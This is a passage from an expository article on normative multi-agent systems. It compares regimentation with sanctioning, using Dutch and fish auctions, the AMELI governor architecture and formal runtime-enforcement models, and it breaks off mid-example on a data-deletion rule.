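# Forcing compliance or leaving agents free to violate rules in open multi-agent systems

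## What is regimentation, and what makes a multi-agent system open?

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several software agents, each with its own goals, interact. Electronic markets and automated negotiations are common examples. A designer can get agents to follow the system's rules in two broad ways. Regimentation means building the system so that no agent can break a rule. Sanctioning leaves agents able to break the rule but attaches a consequence, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or expulsion. The choice between them is hardest in open systems, where the agents come from many different builders and the designer does not know their goals or how they work.

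### Agents, principals and open systems

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, define agents as autonomous entities that make independent decisions and act to achieve their goals. Suppose the buyers and sellers in an online marketplace are programs of this kind. One looks for cheap used cameras and another sells them. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

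The principal also answers for what the agent does. In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) use a marketplace like this one and compare the agent to an accountant who prepares a business owner's government filing. If the filing breaks the law, the owner bears the consequences, unless the accountant has broken a rule of accountancy. The marketplace's rules likewise apply to the people behind the programs. Noriega and colleagues say one could imagine a virtual world whose agents act and answer for themselves, but they consider it more common for agents to represent someone else, especially in commerce.

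The word "open" has two meanings in this literature. Often it means only that agents may enter or leave the system at any time. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006), in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, set a different test, with three parts:

- The internal designs of the agents are not public.
- The agents do not necessarily share a common goal.
- Nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance.

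This test does not depend on whether agents can enter and leave the system. Artikis and Sergot (2008), in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, leave that to a separate procedure for admitting and releasing members. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, combine the two ideas and call a system open when it does not control the agents' decision-making and agents enter and leave at will.

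The camera marketplace is open in all these senses, but the agents' hidden internals matter most here. A designer who could read and rewrite their code could remove any tendency to cheat. Criado and colleagues call this method of regimentation "hard-wiring". The operator of an open marketplace cannot use it, because the code belongs to other people. That leaves what Criado and colleagues call mediation, in which every action passes through a trusted gatekeeper that allows or blocks it.

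Agents with hidden designs and conflicting goals will sometimes break rules, by accident or on purpose. Artikis and Sergot illustrate this with NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information over the internet. A merchant may advertise its goods as better than they are, and a customer's payment order may fail to clear.

### Norms, obligations and violations

Autonomy is an agent's ability to decide for itself what to do, including whether to follow a rule. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action, and that an agent could in principle violate. Fornara and Colombetti (2009), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, express both obligations and prohibitions as commitments. A commitment is a recorded duty of one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor). An obligation is a commitment to perform an action of a given type within a specified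 interval, and a prohibition is a commitment not to perform one. Any action that no rule forbids is permitted. An agent violates a norm by performing a forbidden action or by failing to perform an obligatory one before the interval ends. Agents can also commit themselves, for instance by making a promise.

Yan and colleagues make the timing exact by writing an obligation as *obligation(a, m, g, d)*, where *a* is the agent, *m* a condition that must keep holding for the obligation to stay in force, *g* the state of affairs the agent must bring about, and *d* the deadline. In the marketplace, *a* might be the seller, *g* "the camera is with the carrier", *d* Friday noon, and *m* "the buyer has not cancelled". The obligation starts active. It becomes fulfilled if *g* comes true before *d*, and unfulfilled if *d* arrives first. If the buyer cancels while the obligation is still active, *m* becomes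 false and the obligation becomes inactive, so a seller who keeps the camera has not violated it.

An agent's ability to do something is different from its permission to do it. Artikis and Sergot borrow an example from the logician David Makinson. A priest's superiors forbid him to marry a mixed-religion couple unless the two promise to bring up their children in the priest's faith. He marries them without the promise. The marriage is valid, but the priest may be reprimanded. He was able to perform the ceremony but lacked permission. He also had what Artikis and Sergot call institutional power, because under the church's rules his words counted as a marriage, while the same words from a passer-by would not have.

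### Jones and Sergot's distinction

In this field, the term "regimentation" goes back to a 1993 chapter by the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot. They proposed viewing law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation as "normative systems". Their definition, quoted in Logrippo's *Normative Systems* (2007), covers any group of interacting agents, whether people, computer systems or both, whose conduct it is useful to see as "governed by norms".

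In such a system, what happens can differ from what ought to happen. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) use the library regulations at Imperial College London to show when a designer has to take this difference seriously. A regulation may require a borrower to return a book that is still on the borrower's desk. A description of the library that records only where the books are cannot express that this book ought to be somewhere else. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is designed to express such facts.

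Artikis, Sergot and colleagues describe regimentation as the general strategy of designing mechanisms that force compliance and eliminate behaviour that the rules do not permit. They identify two ways to regiment a rule against certain bids in an automated auction. The system can block the message, so that the forbidden bid never reaches the auctioneer. Alternatively, the designer can change the definition of a valid bid, so that an agent can still send the message but it does not count as a bid and has no effect.

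Following a distinction they credit to Jones and Sergot, Noriega and colleagues contrast regimented systems, where agents cannot violate a constraint, with what they call regulated systems, where agents can violate it but the aim is that they choose not to. Noriega and colleagues argue that a constraint agents could not violate would look less like a norm and more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, because obeying involves a decision and a physical law leaves none to make.

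Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, reach the same view from the agent's side, writing that a regimented norm "is just a fact" to the agent. They illustrate this with chess. In an electronic version, a player cannot move a rook like a bishop because the program does not allow it. A player can make that move on a wooden board, and the opponent or a referee then has to notice and object. The rules are the same in both games, but on the wooden board following them is up to the players.

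This argument is partly about terminology, and its proponents do not apply it strictly. Later in the same chapter, Noriega and colleagues speak of prohibitions "that cannot be violated", which by their opening argument would hardly be norms. The comparison with physics does identify what regimentation removes, which is the agent's decision about whether to comply. It does not show that regimentation is a mistake, since a designer may want a rule that works as reliably as gravity.

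### Inside and outside the computer system

Software can regiment only what it controls. Noriega and colleagues call something endogenous to a system if the system's programs can manipulate it directly, and exogenous if it belongs to the outside world. In their example, a bank can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

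The bank's software controls every change to the balance in its database, so it can refuse any withdrawal that is too large. But it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. The bank can decline to pay when the cheque arrives, which protects the account, but by then the customer has already broken the rule and a shopkeeper may already have handed over the goods. Only a rule and a consequence for breaking it can discourage customers from writing such cheques.

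The line between regimenting a rule and leaving agents free to break it depends in part on how the designer describes the system. In Artikis and Sergot's main version of NetBill, a customer can send an electronic payment order only if the available funds cover the price. They also mention an alternative in which a customer can always send the order, but the intermediary server can transfer the money only if the funds are there. No unfunded payment goes through in either version, but in the alternative a customer can send the electronic equivalent of a bad cheque, which is a violation if the rules forbid it. However, a specification that declares unfunded orders impossible is wrong if a customer's program can send one from its own machine.

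In the camera marketplace, the operator's software receives the bids, so it can determine which arrived on time, who won and how much the winner owes, but it does not hold the camera. Noriega and colleagues say regimentation is "out of the question" for traditional commerce because nobody can prevent a seller from failing to ship paid-for goods or a buyer from refusing to pay. They see an equal need for rules that rely on the parties' choices in online trade. Even the operator's control over the bidding is limited, because the bids travel over computers and networks that the operator does not own.

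Sometimes the system cannot even detect a violation that happens outside it. Criado and colleagues give the example of mWater, an electronic market for water rights modelled on Spanish regulations. The parties to a transfer must register it within fifteen days, but only they can start the registration. Suppose one user sells a right to another for a season and neither registers the sale. The official record still shows the seller as the holder, and nothing in it blocks the seller from using the right. The breach is discovered only when somebody complains.

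Artikis and colleagues conclude that opportunities for effective regimentation are "usually very limited", and that systems therefore need sanctions. How limited they are must depend on the goods being traded, because much less happens outside the software in a market for digital files than in a market for cameras.

### Two meanings of "enforcement"

Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "enforcement" for nearly opposite things. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) needed both meanings in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, because they were translating parts of the European Union's data-protection law into rules that software can apply. They explain that enforcement in law typically means what officials do to end or penalise a violation, while runtime enforcement in computer science means preventing the violation. A runtime enforcer is a software component that watches a running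 system and causes or blocks actions so that a rule always holds. One of their example rules requires a user's consent before any use of that user's data. A runtime enforcer would stop each use that lacks consent, whereas a regulator would fine the company afterwards.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes runtime enforcement from two similar techniques. Runtime verification only detects and flags violations. Runtime adaptation may let a violation happen and then reduce its effects. Runtime enforcement anticipates violations and counters them before they occur.

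Much of the multi-agent literature uses "enforcement" as lawyers do. Grossi and colleagues define it as an institution's reaction to a violation, so a regimented norm, which agents cannot violate, needs no enforcement. Yan and colleagues use "enforcement" both for preventing violations and for responding to them, and add an adjective to distinguish the two.

| Source | Making violation impossible | Leaving violation possible and responding to it |
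|---|---|---|
| Noriega and colleagues | regimentation | regulation, or enforcement |
| Grossi and colleagues | regimentation | enforcement |
| Yan and colleagues | regimented enforcement | regulated enforcement |
| Hublet and colleagues | runtime enforcement | enforcement in the legal sense |

A sentence such as "the platform enforces its refund rule" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the software pays every refund automatically, or that sellers who keep the money lose their accounts. The broad usage of Yan and colleagues causes the least confusion, provided the writer specifies regimentation or sanctioning.

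### Predictability against autonomy

A principal deciding whether to send an agent into a marketplace needs some idea of what will happen there. If sellers ship or fail to ship as they please, a careful buyer stays away. Fornara and Colombetti argue that because nobody can take the compliance of autonomous agents for granted, something has to constrain how the system may evolve, and that the resulting degree of predictability makes it rational for agents to take part. Where regimentation is available, it provides more predictability than any other method.

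Yet a principal sends an agent because it can make decisions, such as how much to bid or when to drop out. An agent running a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys, chooses how far to lower the price at each step. A system that fixed all these choices in advance would be perfectly predictable, but principals would have no reason to send agents to it.

Regimentation can also slow ordinary transactions. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose deliverer must wait while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms that the contents are in order. Nobody would be left with a damaged delivery, but every delivery would take longer and require the addressee to be at home. They see electronic institutions as a way to increase trust between agents and make transactions easier, and here increasing trust makes transactions harder.

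This trade-off is familiar, but how generally it holds is uncertain. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that people often assume regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, and that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally. How much regimentation restricts agents depends on the rule. Closing an auction at noon sharp barely restricts the bidders, while dictating their bids would prevent nearly everything they came to do. Some rules can't be regimented at all, such as the rule that borrowers return library books within two weeks. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* therefore predicts that most institutions will regiment a small number of norms and rely on penalties for the others.

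## When can software perform an agent's duty for it, or block what is forbidden?

Whether a designer can regiment a norm depends first on whether the norm forbids or requires an action. Software can block a forbidden action or give it no effect, but an agent violates an obligation by failing to act, and software can't block inaction. Fornara and Colombetti conclude that the only way to regiment an obligation is for the system to perform the action for an agent that fails to. Two versions of the same auction show why the system can do this for some obligations but not others.

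### An auctioneer that falls silent

Fornara and Colombetti use a Dutch auction to explain why a system can't easily take over an agent's duty when the agent has to set a value for itself. Suppose a software agent is the auctioneer, the price of a crate of fish has fallen to €20, and the auctioneer goes silent. The system that runs the auction can tell that a new, lower price is due, but the rules don't determine whether it should be €19.90, €15 or some other amount. An auctioneer might take small steps when it expects a bid soon and large ones when nobody seems interested. A capable program could pick a plausible price, but the system's operator would then be making a choice that the rules give to the auctioneer.

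Later in the same paper they write out a norm for a Dutch auction in which the system does take over. It contains three fixed quantities. If δ seconds pass after an announcement and nobody accepts the price, the auctioneer must announce a new price within λ seconds, and the new price must be exactly κ lower than the last one. With δ at three seconds, λ at two seconds and κ at 50 cents, a round would go like this:

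1. The auctioneer announces €20.
2. Three seconds later nobody has accepted. The system creates a commitment, with the auctioneer as debtor and the auction house as creditor, to announce €19.50 within two seconds.
3. If the auctioneer announces €19.50 in time, it has fulfilled the commitment and the three-second wait starts again.
4. If the two seconds run out first, the auctioneer has violated the commitment. The system may now announce €19.50 itself, and the auctioneer also faces a fine and a loss of reputation.

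The bidders see the same prices whether or not the auctioneer does its job. The system can take over because the designer has fixed each price cut at κ. In the first version the auctioneer decides how far to cut the price, but in this version it decides only when to speak within a two-second window. The system therefore only has to subtract κ and keep time, and an auction house would gain nothing at this step from using a skilled auctioneer agent.

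The system's instructions have to be exact, as an earlier draft of the norm shows. In the short version of the paper, published in 2008, Fornara and Colombetti authorised the system to announce an unspecified "value". But they also describe the system as a special agent that makes no decisions and only follows specifications written before the interaction starts, so it has no means of choosing a value. The 2009 version removes the need to choose by replacing "value" with the last price minus κ.

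A designer could leave the auctioneer more freedom than this norm does. The rule might let the auctioneer announce any lower price within λ seconds, and have the system cut the price by κ only if no announcement comes. The auctioneer would then lose its choice of price for a round only if it failed to act in time. The system needs exact instructions for its own action, but that action only has to be one of the ways the agent could have fulfilled its duty.

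Under the norm as written, the system steps in after the deadline, when the auctioneer has already committed a violation. The norm therefore guarantees that the price will fall but does not prevent the auctioneer from breaking its commitment. Preventing the violation would require the system to announce the price just before the two seconds ran out, or the designer to replace the auctioneer's duty with a timer that lowers the price. These designs are nearly equivalent for the bidders, but only the norm as written leaves a violation on the auctioneer's record.

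### What the system needs in order to step in

The takeover in the Dutch auction works because the system meets four conditions, and it would fail if any of them were missing:

- The system has the means to perform the action.
- The system has the authority to perform it, so that the action counts under the rules.
- The rules fix every detail of the action.
- The system knows that the deadline has passed and that the agent has not acted.

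Software can announce a price for an agent just by sending a message, but it can pay for an agent only if it can reach the money. In *An Operational Approach to Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Viganò, Fornara and Colombetti, 2005), the winner of a Dutch auction becomes committed to pay within a set time but may break that commitment. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) specifies a fish auction in which the buyer can't default on this duty. Every buyer has credit with the auction house, a bid is valid only if the credit covers the price, and the software charges the buyer's account as soon as the auctioneer declares the sale. The software can pay for the buyer because the auction house demands credit before the bidding starts. Buyers must also take their fish away immediately, because the house neither stores nor delivers it, but the software has no means of performing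 that duty for them.

In Fornara and Colombetti's model, a message announcing a price sets the price only if the sender is authorised to set it, and ordinarily only the auctioneer is. If the system sent "€19.50" without an authorisation, the price would remain €20. The norm therefore grants the system an authorisation when the auctioneer violates its commitment, and another rule withdraws it after use. Because an agent may hold an authorisation and never use it, Fornara and Colombetti add a rule of the form "when this event happens, and this condition holds, do this". This rule makes the system announce the price when the auctioneer violates its commitment. The system makes no choices of its own, so only a software failure could prevent the announcement.

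Many duties don't meet the requirement that the rules fix every detail. Noriega gives two examples in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. Public procurement follows standard steps but often leaves officials some discretion, and medical protocols must leave physicians free to deal with atypical cases. Software could publish a call for tenders on the date the law requires, and it could choose the winner if the rules said that the lowest price wins. But if the rules require an official to judge which bid offers the best service, software can't perform that duty for the official, however good its judgement.

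To detect a missed deadline, the system needs a clock and a complete record of the agent's actions. Fornara and Colombetti assume that any action the system has not recorded did not happen. They introduce this assumption for checking prohibitions, but a system that acts for an inactive agent also relies on it. The assumption is safe for price announcements, which have no effect unless they pass through the system, but not for actions that agents can take elsewhere. For example, if a buyer had already paid a seller in cash, software that checked only its own ledger would charge the buyer again.

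Fornara and Colombetti acknowledge that performing an agent's duty for it violates the agent's autonomy, but they accept it as a way to recover from an undesirable state. A stalled auction is a clear case, since the seller and all the bidders are waiting for the auctioneer, who loses little when the system makes an announcement the rules already required.

A system can sometimes recover from an unfulfilled duty without performing the missing action itself. Fornara and Colombetti describe a conference at which a referee misses the deadline for reviewing a paper. Nobody else can supply that referee's judgement, but the organisers can assign the paper to another referee, and in this example the rules oblige them to. The conference then gets its review, although the first referee's duty remains unfulfilled.

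### Selling a thing and destroying it

For prohibitions, Fornara and Colombetti distinguish two kinds of action. A natural action, such as opening a door or delivering a product, takes effect through physical law. An institutional action, such as opening an auction or transferring ownership, takes effect only because the participants' rules recognise it. Viganò and colleagues make the same distinction for the properties of a book. Its size is a natural property, while its price and owner exist only by common agreement. An agent changes the owner by sending a message that the rules treat as a sale, and cannot do so by physically acting on the book.

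Fornara and Colombetti compare selling an object with destroying it. A sale depends on agreement, so under the participants' rules it can be voided and ownership returned to the seller, but no rule can restore a destroyed object. From this, they infer that regimentation in general cannot prevent agents from performing forbidden natural actions.

The inference is slightly too hasty, because somebody may be able to prevent an action that nobody can undo. In the traditional Spanish fish auction that Noriega describes, buyers must pay the auction house before they can take their fish away. Carrying off a crate is a natural action, but the house can prevent it because the crates are in its building. Software could do the same with an electronic lock on the storeroom. Fornara and Colombetti's "in general" allows for such cases, which are rare in open systems because the participants usually hold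 the goods themselves.

Voiding also has limits. If the auction house cancels a sale after the buyer has cooked the fish, the record will again show the seller as the owner, but the seller will have no fish. Noriega calls the rules that tie an institution's records to things in the world "grounding conventions". In the fish market, they include the labels on the boxes, the way buyers prove their identity, and the arrangements for moving money and delivering fish. When the record changes and the facts can't be changed to match, somebody has to pay compensation. Preventing an institutional action from taking effect is therefore safer than canceling it once people have relied on it.

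### Withholding authorisation or creating a commitment

In Fornara and Colombetti's model, a designer can forbid an institutional action in two ways. The designer can withhold the authorisation, so that the action has no effect, or leave the authorisation in place and give the agent a commitment not to use it.

Authorisations can carry conditions. Viganò and colleagues give the example of an auctioneer who may open an auction only if at least two participants have registered. If the auctioneer sends the opening message when only one has registered, the message does not count as the institutional action of opening the auction, so there is nothing to cancel or compensate.

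Suppose an auctioneer is authorised to lower prices but has committed not to go below €10. If it announces €9, the price becomes €9 and a bidder can accept it, but the auctioneer has violated its commitment. As with the priest in Makinson's example, the act takes effect even though the agent lacked permission for it.

Withholding authorisation gives a stronger guarantee than a commitment, which leaves the decision with the agent. Fornara and Colombetti mention an auctioneer who breaks one of the auction house's norms because it conflicts with a country's trade rules. With a commitment, the auctioneer can obey the trade rules and answer to the house afterwards. If the house instead withheld authorisation for an action the trade rules required, the auctioneer could not comply with them.

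Mistakes in the rules also have different effects under the two methods. In D'Inverno and colleagues' specification of the fish auction, the auctioneer can declare a winner only if the price is at or below the reserve price, the level at which the house withdraws the fish from sale. This must be a slip, because the auctioneer can call new prices only above the reserve. Software that ran the specification as printed would never complete a sale. Viganò and colleagues make a similar slip by reversing the inequality in a norm meant to forbid prices below the reserve, so that it forbids prices above the reserve instead. But this norm only creates a commitment, so the fish would still sell, and the system would record violations that nobody had intended to define. A person could then notice them and correct the rule.

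### How AMELI filters messages

Fornara and Colombetti's example of blocking by authorisation is AMELI, a software platform from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona. AMELI runs electronic institutions, which are software environments modelled on human institutions such as auction houses. Agents in these environments interact only by sending messages. An electronic institution divides its activity into scenes, such as registering, bidding and settling accounts. For each scene, the designer writes a protocol that fixes which messages an agent in a given role can send at each point.

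Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe how the platform applies these protocols to agents whose code it can't inspect. Each outside agent communicates with a single program called a governor, which belongs to the institution. The governor is the agent's only channel to the other participants. When an agent wants to place a bid, the following happens:

1. The agent sends the bid to its governor.
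2. The governor tells the agent whether it has accepted the message for processing, refused it as incorrect or failed to understand it.
3. The governor forwards an accepted message to the scene manager, a program that runs the scene.
4. The scene manager checks whether the protocol allows this message at this point, and whether the message meets any further conditions, such as a minimum quantity.
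5. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the state of the scene and sends the bid to the governors of the agents it is meant for. They pass it on, and the sender's governor reports success.
6. If the bid is invalid, the state of the scene doesn't change and the other agents never receive the bid. The sender's governor reports the failure and the reason for it.

Esteva and colleagues show this happening in a market where buyers and sellers both submit offers. A buyer agent called BIGWire tries to submit a demand for zero units at €18. A condition in the specification rules this out, so the scene manager rejects the message, which never counts as a bid in the market, and the governor informs BIGWire.

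AMELI also controls movement between scenes, which lets a designer handle some obligations indirectly. In d'Inverno and colleagues' fish market, a buyer who leaves the auction can go to the accountant's office or to the exit, but the exit is open only to buyers who have made no purchases. The governor can't make a buyer visit the accountant, but it can block any other route out. This turns a duty to pay into a prohibition on leaving without paying, and software is much better at blocking actions than at compelling them. The method works only if the buyer wants to go somewhere. A buyer whose program has crashed, or whose principal has lost interest, stays where it is and leaves the bill unpaid.

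Beyond this, AMELI mostly keeps records of obligations. Each governor maintains a list of what its agent owes, which the agent can request at any time. When a trader accepts an offer, the governor adds the duty to pay, but recording the duty does not make the trader pay. The governor removes the duty when the trader pays.

Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu explain in *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* that the platform can't force an agent to act, move to another scene or shut down, so a scene can deadlock when the agent that has to speak next stalls or never turns up. D'Inverno and colleagues' auction can deadlock in this way. If nobody bids within 200 milliseconds, the software subtracts a set step from the price. The auctioneer must then either call the new price or withdraw the fish, but the protocol sets no time limit. If the auctioneer agent hangs at that moment, the auction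 stops even though the software has already calculated the next price. Fornara and Colombetti's norm covers this situation by giving the system the authority to make the announcement.

Ceballos and colleagues propose replacing the missing agent. They add a program called a dispatcher, which keeps a list of the agents in the institution and the roles that each type can play. When a scene lacks a participant, the dispatcher invites suitable agents to join, but they may refuse. If too few accept, the dispatcher can start new agents from stored code, up to a limit for each type. Ceballos and colleagues tested this on an information-auditing process, and give the example of a university that checks each academic's file as part of an evaluation.

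The dispatcher suits roles that belong to the institution's own staff, because the institution has the code for those agents and is responsible for what they do. It could start a new auditor, but if it replaced an outside participant, such as a buyer that had left, the new buyer would have no principal to pay for its purchases. The dispatcher also helps less when the original agent is present but stalled and no other agent may play its role.

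### The electronic fish markets

The fish markets test this architecture outside the laboratory. In the traditional auction at Blanes, on the Catalan coast, an auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine". In *MASFIT*, Cuni, Esteva and colleagues (2004) connected an electronic institution running on AMELI to the computer systems of real auction houses, so that software agents could bid alongside the people in the hall. Noriega describes MASFIT as a production system, meaning one built for actual trading.

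Prices in these auctions fall by four steps a second, which leaves little time for a message to travel from a distant computer. Buyers' agents therefore bid through a program called a remote control, which belongs to the institution and runs on a computer at the auction house. Each agent sends its remote control the price it is willing to pay for a lot, and the remote control bids when the falling price reaches that figure. In one run that Cuni and colleagues monitored, three agents ordered bids of €12, €12.50 and €10 for the same lot in Tarragona. The remote control with the €12.50 order would bid first of the three, unless somebody in the hall bid sooner.

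The remote control acts in the agent's place without reducing the agent's discretion. In Fornara and Colombetti's auction, the designer chose the size of the price cut in advance so that the system could make it. With the remote control, the buyer's agent chooses the price in advance, and the system handles only the timing. Bidding is optional, so this isn't regimentation, but the same arrangement could work for obligations. An auctioneer agent could give the system its planned price cuts before the auction began, and the system could make them if the auctioneer stopped responding.

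MASFIT also regiments admission. Each auction house admits a buyer's agent only if the human buyer has registered with that house. An agent may therefore be able to bid in Tarragona but not in Vilanova, even though the same institution connects both.

Noriega writes that a governor leaves its agent no way to break the institution's conventions. This claim about the system's design is plausible for messages, since an agent can send them only through its governor. It doesn't extend to what people do outside the system. The fish market also depends on fishermen bringing their catch to the auction house instead of selling it privately, and Noriega notes that contracts and other legal instruments usually secure such commitments. If two buyers agreed by telephone not to bid against each other, their governors would receive no message to block.

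Even perfect compliance does not ensure that an auction works. Under the traditional rules, if several buyers bid at the same price, the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher one. People rarely tie twice in a row, but two software agents with the same bidding strategy may tie every time, even though both are following all the rules. Noriega reports that the designers of an electronic fish market have to add a way of breaking ties to prevent this deadlock.

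### When two institutions overlap

Filtering works in the fish market because one specification determines which messages count. Fornara and Colombetti argue that filtering fails when more than one institution contributes rules to the same system. In their example, an auction house sells goods by Dutch auction, and they treat the auction house and the Dutch auction as separate institutions. The Dutch auction has general rules about prices and winners, which any auction house could reuse. The auction house also has its own agreements with the people whose goods it sells.

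Suppose a seller and an auction house agree on a minimum price of €100 for a painting. After the painting fails to sell in several auctions, the house sets a reserve price of €80 for the next one without changing the agreement. The auctioneer, who is authorised to go down to the reserve, sells the painting for €85. The sale is valid and the buyer owns the painting, but the auction house has broken its commitment to the seller. In Fornara and Colombetti's example, the house can make amends by paying the seller the difference, here €15, within fifteen days, and the seller may lower the house's public reputation.

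A governor applying the rules of the Dutch auction would allow the €85 price, because those rules authorise it. The agreement with the seller belongs to the other institution. In Fornara and Colombetti's model, one institution can forbid an action that another has authorised, but can't void it. The buyer therefore gets the painting, whatever the auction house had promised.

This restriction protects people who belong to only one of the institutions. Viganò and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which the auctioneer has a commitment to the auction house not to announce a price below the reserve. They point out that the bidders aren't party to this agreement and may not even know about it. If the auction house could void a sale because the auctioneer broke this agreement, a bidder who had followed every visible rule could lose the painting, and few bidders would trust the auction.

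The designer can avoid the problem by merging the rules. D'Inverno and colleagues put the reserve price into the fish auction itself, as a condition on the auctioneer's messages, and the software rejects any new price at or below it. A designer could do the same with the seller's minimum. Fornara and Colombetti's conclusion that filtering isn't feasible with several institutions therefore depends on keeping the institutions separate. There are good reasons to do so. If they were merged, the Dutch auction's rules would no longer be a standard component that any auction house could adopt, and the program that checks prices would need access to every private agreement that might affect a sale. When the institutions have different owners, as with a marketplace and a trader's professional association, the owners may also be unwilling to let each other add conditions to their rules.

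When duties overlap, the system's help can also cause violations. Suppose the price of the painting stands at €100, nobody has accepted it, and the Dutch auction's rules require a cut of €5. The auctioneer stays silent to honour the agreement with the seller. After λ seconds the system announces €95, as Fornara and Colombetti's norm provides. This breaks the auction house's commitment, which, as they write it, excludes any price below the minimum and doesn't mention who sets the price. Viganò and colleagues suggest that an agent caught between conflicting duties can work out which one it would lose less by violating. The auctioneer did this when it chose to stay silent, but the system overrode its choice.

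## How can a designer tell in advance which rules software can guarantee?

For the auctions, answering this question meant checking each duty by hand. Research on runtime enforcement offers a more systematic method. The designer writes the rule in a formal language and lists the actions the software can trigger and those it can stop. A program can then often work out whether the software can guarantee the rule whatever the agents do.

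### From halting a program to acting for it

The weakest useful enforcer can only halt the system. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider specified precisely which security rules such an enforcer can guarantee by monitoring a program as it runs. The monitor checks the program's actions one at a time and terminates the program if the next action would break the rule.

As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can guarantee only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite moment. "No bids after noon" is a safety property because the first late bid breaks it and nothing later can repair it. "The buyer eventually pays" is not a safety property, because a buyer who hasn't paid yet may still pay later, so there is never a moment when the monitor can detect a violation and step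 in.

Halting is also a crude remedy, since it would close a whole marketplace over one late bid. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Edit Automata* (2005), distinguish four kinds of monitor by their powers:

- A truncation automaton can only terminate the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, so the late bid disappears and the auction goes on.
- An insertion automaton can terminate the program or add actions of its own.
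- An edit automaton can terminate, drop and add.

Edit automata can guarantee some rules that aren't safety properties, partly because they can hold actions back. A monitor could withhold the order to release a camera until the payment arrived, then let both through together. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), call this ability unrealistic, and later models leave it out. A running program often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, so it can't wait indefinitely for a monitor to decide.

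The early models also assumed that the monitor could stop any action it saw. Basin and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2012 by separating the actions an enforcer can control from those it can only observe. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) illustrates the difference with a set of doors. The software can close a door or keep it closed, but it can't hold a door open, and it detects a knock only when it happens, so it can't prevent one. It can therefore guarantee that no door reopens two to five time units after it last opened, but not that nobody knocks, even though both rules are safety properties.

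To enforce deadlines, software must also be able to act on its own initiative, because a monitor that only reacts to actions can't respond to an agent's inaction. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) describe proactive enforcers, which can act before the deadline passes. These enforcers also derive the necessary action from the rule, so the designer doesn't have to specify it in a separate instruction, whereas Fornara and Colombetti did.

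### What an enforcer can observe, stop and start

The same group that wrote the 2025 paper had already combined these powers in one model. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), also built a tool called WhyEnf that checks rules against the model and enforces them. The supervised system reports its actions to the enforcer as events with timestamps, and every kind of event belongs to one of three groups:

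- Causable events are actions that the enforcer can trigger, such as deleting a record.
- Suppressable events are actions that it can stop before they happen, such as using a record.
- Only-observable events are actions that it can neither trigger nor stop, such as a user's request for deletion.

An event's group depends partly on how engineers build the system. Data use becomes suppressable if the system always checks with the enforcer before using data, and deletion becomes causable if the enforcer has an interface for deleting particular items.

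The enforcer can intervene at three points:

1. Before the system performs suppressable actions, it sends the enforcer the set of events *D*. The enforcer replies with a reactive command containing a set *D*<sub>S</sub> of events to suppress and a set *D*<sub>C</sub> of events to cause. The system then performs (*D* \ *D*<sub>S</sub>) ∪ *D*<sub>C</sub>, which is everything in *D* except *D*<sub>S</sub>, plus everything in *D*<sub>C</sub>.
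2. After the system performs actions that the enforcer can't suppress, it reports them. The enforcer can reply only by causing further actions.
3. Just before each tick of the clock, the enforcer can send a proactive command that causes actions, even if the system has reported nothing.

Soundness and transparency describe how well an enforcer works. Let σ be the sequence of timed events that the system would produce by itself, *E*(σ) the sequence after the enforcer's changes, and *P* the set of all sequences that comply with the rule. The enforcer is sound if *E*(σ) is in *P* for every σ, so that the rule always holds. It is transparent if *E*(σ) = σ for every σ in *P*, so that it changes nothing when the system would have complied anyway. A rule is enforceable if it has a sound enforcer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an enforcer that blocked every bid would soundly enforce the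 ban on late bids.

These definitions describe the events as the enforcer sees them. For the guarantee to hold in the real system, the enforcer must see events in the order in which they happen, and it must be fast enough. Hublet and colleagues express the speed condition as

*t* > δ<sub>S</sub> + 2δ<sub>S↔E</sub> + δ<sub>E</sub>

where *t* is the time between two clock ticks, δ<sub>S</sub> the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out commands, δ<sub>S↔E</sub> the longest time a message takes between system and enforcer, and δ<sub>E</sub> the longest time the enforcer needs to reply. The message time counts twice because the report has to travel one way and the command the other.

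Suppose the system needs 10 milliseconds, each of the two messages 20 and the enforcer 96, for a total of 146 milliseconds. The Catalan fish auctions have four price steps a second, or 250 milliseconds per step, so an enforcer with these delays could keep up. If each message took 80 milliseconds, the total would be 266 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Deleting data by day 40

One of Hublet and colleagues' examples is a rule from data-protection law: if a user requests the deletion of some data, the system must delete them within 30 days. They write it as

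□(∀*c*, *d*, *u*. deletion_request(*c*, *d*, *u*) → ◇<sub>[0,30]</sub> delete(*c*, *d*, *u*))

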